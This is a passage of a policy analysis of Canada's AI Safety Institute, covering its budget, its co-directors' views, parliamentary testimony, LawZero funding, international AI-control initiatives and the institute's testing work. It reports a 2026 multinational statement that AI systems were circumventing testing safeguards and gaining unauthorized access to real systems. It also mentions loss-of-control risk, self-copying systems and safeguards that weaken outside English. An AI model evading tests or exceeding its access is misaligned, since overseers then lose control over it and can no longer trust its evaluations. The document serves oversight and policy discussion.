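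Papernot gave practical reasons for starting there. He said that even developers understand very little about how general-purpose models work, and that regulators need access to people who do. He wanted research on how to train models with desirable properties, test for those properties and monitor the models afterward. He also said that existing privacy technologies could not adequately protect health data from general-purpose AI. This qualifies what he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology a year earlier, that differential privacy worked well with AI. The method may work for a defined analysis but give too little protection when a model takes in all kinds of records and answers any question.

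#### Safety as a condition of adoption

Canadian policy promotes both AI adoption and AI safety, and the co-directors argued that adoption depends on safety. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," Régis said in the webinar. Papernot called safety "a prerequisite" for adopting AI and sustaining the innovation that comes from it.

Taken literally, her sentence is too strong, because people use products they distrust when the products are convenient or an employer requires them. It also concerns people's opinions, which can be too favourable or too unfavourable. The tweets that Régis described to Parliament in 2024 suggest that some people are enthusiastic about AI because they don't know its limits. If so, people can adopt AI well before it is safe.

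Her other argument is stronger. If a serious problem appears after hospitals or courts rely on a system, they may have to withdraw it and may hesitate to try the next one. Preventing the problem costs less than recovering from it. This gives a government that wants growth a reason to pay for safety research, though the argument is strongest for failures that people would notice, because hidden harms don't slow adoption. Papernot seemed aware that a system's reputation may not match its safety, since he also wanted the program to help the public understand what AI systems can do and, to some extent, how they work.

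#### Public research on a small budget

The program's $27 million is small compared with what companies spend. Lowey compared it with Amazon, whose chief executive expected capital spending of about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, mostly for AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend $27 million in less than two hours.

Régis saw no easy solution but argued that governments should fund independent research, because the gap will otherwise keep growing. Papernot said the federal government's $2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat", giving academics barely enough to do the work. Neither suggested that public researchers could match the companies. The best argument for the program is that it can study questions that companies have little commercial reason to pursue and publish the answers. The co-directors said its work would generally be public and open source, so that outsiders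 could check it. Cheaper ways to audit models, such as Papernot's cryptographic proofs, would also make a small budget go further.

#### Statements since February 2025

When CIFAR announced the first Catalyst Grants in June 2025, it published a joint statement in which the co-directors welcomed the grants' range, "from misinformation to safety in AI applications to scientific discovery". Papernot's summary for the Steacie Prize that year is about attacks and leaks, which he had also discussed in Parliament. In *Inspiring women in AI*, an undated interview with the publisher Taylor & Francis from after her appointment, Régis said she was "especially concerned" about the risks to democratic institutions. She had also discussed those risks in February 2024.

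These statements continue the co-directors' earlier themes, but they are too brief to show whether either now gives more weight to long-term risks. The four Canadian projects announced in February 2026 moved the program further into alignment research. Those grants are weak evidence that the co-directors' views have changed, because they came out of the British institute's alignment competition.

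## Where views of the institute's task differ, and what its record shows

The co-directors argue that people won't adopt AI unless they think it is safe, which is also the government's main reason for having CAISI. Officials wrote in ISED's 2025 briefing that public trust is "essential for successful AI adoption and innovation", and CAISI's website gives much the same reason. Critics outside government disagree with Ottawa, and sometimes with each other, about which risks the institute should study first and how much a body of its size and powers can do.

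### The main positions

The government's argument covers only some of the reasons Canadian companies hold back from adopting AI. BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy* reports that in November 2024 the lawyer Carole Piovesan cited a Statistics Canada survey in which most companies did not plan to adopt AI, many because they thought it irrelevant to their work. Safer models would not change those companies' minds. Frédéric Gonzalo, a consultant who trains small businesses to use AI, told the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025 that uncertainty about the rules paralyzes them. CAISI can publish guidance for these businesses but has no power to write the rules.

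At the February 2024 hearing where Régis also testified, Yoshua Bengio told members of Parliament that superhuman AI could arrive within two decades, "and even possibly in the next few years", according to openparliament.ca. He argued that nobody was ready for it to come that early, so an imperfect law that officials could adapt was better than a late one. AIDA would have taken about two years to become enforceable, and he wanted some duties to apply as soon as it passed.

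Bengio's main proposal was a registry through which the developer of any system above a set level of capability would report its safety measures and assessments to the government. A regulator would use those reports to set conditions for future permits. Developers would have to register a system and demonstrate its safety before they finished training it, and again before anyone deployed it. Bengio wanted companies that spend billions building such systems to be responsible for showing that the systems are safe. He also wanted the law to cover systems that could easily help someone make weapons, manipulate people as well as a human can, or copy themselves against instructions.

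His proposal has the same problem as Papernot's cryptographic proofs, because nobody has a precise definition of a safe model. A strict regulator might have to refuse every permit for the most capable systems, and a lenient one might accept whatever tests the company chose to run. Canada has tried neither version. The June 2026 strategy has a first pillar called "protecting Canadians", but it contains no new rules for how companies should use AI, according to interviews with experts in *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026).

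A month after CAISI's launch, two researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, called it "a valuable step". In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, Matthew da Mota and Duncan Cass-Beggs (2024) also thought it unclear whether CAISI would put the gravest risks first, by which they meant loss of control and the misuse of advanced systems, which no country can deal with alone. They wanted CAISI to fund research on governance too, including when a developer may build a system with dangerous capabilities and how governments should respond together in an emergency. CIFAR's second round of Catalyst Grants partly meets this request by including social scientists and humanists, though several of their projects are about persuasion and trust in chatbots.

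Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada, sees CAISI as a small beginning. A member of Parliament asked him what had come of his January 2024 recommendations, which included a central AI agency and money for safety research. He listed CAISI's creation among "some baby steps in the right direction" and said it was not enough, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*. He also wants two things that CAISI could advise on but not do itself: make AI a priority for the whole cabinet, and have Canada prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once they see no alternative.

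### Present harms or loss of control

When Tessari L'Allié testified to the House of Commons ethics committee in January 2026, the Conservative member Michael Barrett responded by pointing to harms that had already happened. Chatbots had encouraged vulnerable people to take their own lives, and people were using AI to make sexual images of children. Barrett said "we might first have to address" these harms, however catastrophic the later risks might be.

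Vas Bednar, managing director of the Canadian SHIELD Institute for Public Policy, had made a related argument to the same committee a month earlier, appearing with da Mota, who was by then her colleague. She wanted governments to focus on systems already in use, such as software that sets rents and grocery prices or makes payments without a person starting them.

Barrett and Bednar were discussing what Parliament should regulate, not CAISI's research. Their arguments apply only partly to the institute, because other bodies can take on many present harms. The Competition Bureau, for example, was already preparing a study of algorithmic pricing. It is harder to name another federal body whose job is to study loss of control, which is a fairly good reason for CAISI to give that risk more weight than Parliament does.

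Tessari L'Allié agreed that present harms need attention, but he treated them mainly as early signs of worse harms. He estimated that smarter-than-human AI was two to five years away and said that work on international agreements had to start at once because they take so long. He described himself as a generalist and relied on what people in the leading laboratories say. Their chief executives have a commercial interest in promising fast progress, but he also cited engineers who had left as whistle-blowers and don't share that interest. If he is right, such a system could appear before CAISI's first five-year grant runs out around 2029.

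By September 2026 the two sides had less to argue about, because some of the behaviour people feared had occurred. That month, Canada and 19 other countries declared that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorized access to real systems, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Such an incident is both a present harm and a small loss of control, so research on AI agents that act on their own is relevant to both concerns.

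CAISI's own work covers several kinds of risk. Its government-directed projects include detecting deepfakes and exploring the risks of autonomous agents. The CIFAR stream first emphasized known and emerging risks and has since moved toward some alignment research. ISED's briefings do not divide the spending by type of risk, which would show which risks CAISI puts first. The right order depends mostly on how fast AI systems improve, and CAISI's own testing could provide evidence on that.

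### The government's moves in autumn 2026

The government gave much more attention to the gravest risks in September 2026. On the 16th, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, to develop what LawZero (2026) described as a fundamentally new form of advanced AI. Canada's share is $150 million and Germany's is 100 million euros, according to Yoon (2026) in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and form a partnership for computing power in Canada.

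Two days later, Solomon convened a meeting of ministers from like-minded countries on AI safety. Carney then signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations General Assembly. ISED dates the call's launch to 21 September, while The Canadian Press dates the joint statement to 22 September. The signatories, who include Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

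At about the same time, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. His opposition matters because, as David Duvenaud told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, all the important laboratories trying to build human-level AI are basically in the United States. Duvenaud, who also sits on the minister's AI safety advisory group, thought Canada should build a coalition of middle powers, arguing that Washington and Beijing would have to include it in negotiations if it grew large enough. The Call, a declaration by 20 countries, is a start on such a coalition, but it doesn't give any of them access to an American model.

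Solomon's other proposal is a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release. He discussed it with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had suggested a body like the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates financial regulators in large economies. That board cannot enforce its recommendations and relies on national regulators to carry them out. Canada has no general AI regulator to carry out an AI board's recommendations, so Ottawa would need a new law or AI companies' cooperation.

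The board did not yet exist on 3 December, when Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something had to be in place very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

CAISI has a definite part in only one of the autumn's moves, the renewed partnership with the United Kingdom. On 13 October the two governments recommitted CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute to working together. ISED lists three areas of work:

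- common security standards, designed so that each country can recognize practices used in the other
- more sharing of information, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and New Zealand
- regular technical exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them

The statement also mentions the Call and the September ministers' meeting but gives CAISI no role in either. The LawZero money is a separate federal investment, and neither Solomon nor Carney is known to have given CAISI a place on the proposed board. Staff in CAISI's office may well have helped prepare these initiatives, since international engagement is their job. But when reporters asked in September about Canada's leadership, Solomon cited the $150 million for Bengio's work, which he called a "very leading" role, according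 to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*.

### Funding research or testing frontier models

Elissa Strome of CIFAR made the case for research when CAISI started, telling BetaKit that scientists still had much to learn about how AI systems make decisions, how they develop capabilities and why they hallucinate, or state false things as fact. Testers who don't understand these things can report only how a model behaved in the situations they tried. The argument for testing is that a test before release can still change what the company does. A research project may take a year or two, and a developer can release several models in that time.

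CAISI does some of both. By late 2025 it had started 13 projects in the government-directed stream, according to ISED. They cover deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, autonomous agents, and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The briefing does not list the projects individually or report any results.

The joint evaluations have a slightly fuller public record. CAISI and its partners published test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. CAISI also took part in multilingual evaluations led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, with contributions in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Such tests are useful because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in a language that its developers checked less carefully. ISED does not name the models or give the scores in its account, so readers cannot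 tell whether the safeguards were weaker in those three languages.

Some of CAISI's silence may be deliberate. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs expected the NRC's stream to include classified projects, and a tester who finds a serious weakness has good reason not to publish instructions for exploiting it. CAISI could still name the model, describe the kind of test and report whether the developer fixed the problem. Its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on 8 July 2026, advises evaluators on best practices for reporting evaluations so that people can understand the results and use them responsibly. CAISI has not yet given the public a comparable account of its own 13 projects.

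There is no public evidence that CAISI gets access to models before their release. The only developer ISED names as a partner is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. The memorandum of understanding with Cohere is part of an effort to work with industry on safety research and testing, but ISED does not mention early access. Even full access to Cohere's models would do little to address the concern about loss of control, because Tessari L'Allié's examples of companies racing to build smarter-than-human AI were OpenAI and Google.

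Forcing foreign companies to cooperate could also conflict with Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. Bednar told the House of Commons ethics committee that the agreement's digital chapter prevents Canada from auditing algorithms. This overstates the restriction, because the agreement lets a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation or examination. But CAISI is not a regulator, so it probably could not use this exception.

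Working with the British institute may be a way around the problem. ISED says the October partnership combines Canada's strengths in research with the United Kingdom's expertise in testing, which suggests that the Canadian government doesn't expect CAISI to become a second British institute. This division of labour is sensible if the British share what they learn. So far the two governments have agreed only to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, and the British may not be free to share what a company tells them in confidence. CAISI would answer most of the criticism of its testing if it obtained an unreleased model from a leading developer and published what it found.

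### A place inside ISED or independence

In 2024, Régis objected to placing an AI regulator inside the department that funds AI. CAISI is not a regulator, but a weaker form of the objection applies because CAISI and its partners choose what to test and what to publish. ISED's job includes helping Canadian technology companies grow, so the department would have a reason to keep the finding quiet if CAISI found a serious flaw in a Cohere model. There is no sign that this has happened.

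The institute's purpose adds to the difficulty. ISED officials wrote that CAISI aims to "build awareness and trust among Canadians", but an accurate report that a popular model is dangerous should reduce people's trust in it. Awareness and trust are compatible aims only if CAISI is free to publish such reports.

Strome told BetaKit that the federal government had to lead CAISI, because countries must work together on AI and that takes "policy expertise and diplomatic expertise". The October partnership supports her view, since an organization outside government could not easily receive sensitive reports through the Five Eyes. But a separate public agency with its own budget could do the same work outside ISED. Independence would also give CAISI some protection from changes of minister, a problem Barrett raised about AI oversight in general in December 2025. The CIFAR stream, with its own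 Research Council, already has some distance from the department.

The government's funding of LawZero created another overlap, because LawZero is Bengio's nonprofit and he also chairs the minister's AI safety advisory group. The group does not award money, so the overlap is not evidence of wrongdoing, but outsiders have reason to look carefully at any advice it gives about LawZero's approach. ISED could help by publishing the group's minutes, which record any conflicts of interest.

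The terms of the Cohere memorandum would be the best test of CAISI's independence, because they should show whether the company or the department can delay or block a report.

### Whether the budget fits the task

The CIFAR research program's known awards use only about a sixth of its funding, so a lack of money does not seem to have limited it so far. The number of good proposals and the pace of the competitions are more likely limits.

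The $23 million for CAISI's office and the NRC's projects averages $4.6 million a year. At an assumed annual cost of $150,000 a person, that would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing. A team of that size could contribute usefully to joint evaluations but could not test every major model in depth, especially since some of the staff have to handle policy and international work.

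The second $50 million could change this if most of it went to testing. McLauchlan reported that the June strategy committed more than $200 million in total to CAISI and the three national AI institutes, so CAISI's share was less than a quarter.

Canada's $150 million for LawZero is three times CAISI's original budget and about 33 times the total of the CIFAR program's known awards. In 2024, Da Mota and Cass-Beggs argued that because the next generation of general-purpose systems might cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, Canada would do better to support smaller systems that are safe by design than to try to produce the next OpenAI. LawZero fits that description fairly well. But the money goes to one organization with one main approach, whereas CIFAR has spread its much smaller sum over 24 projects. If LawZero's approach fails, Canada will lose far more than it would if any one Catalyst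 Grant failed.

CAISI would be a natural body to test LawZero's systems and report on whether they are as safe as Bengio hopes. It could do this because LawZero depends on federal money, and the government could make access a condition of the funding. That condition would not work on the large American developers, and a bigger budget for CAISI would not oblige them to hand over an unreleased model.
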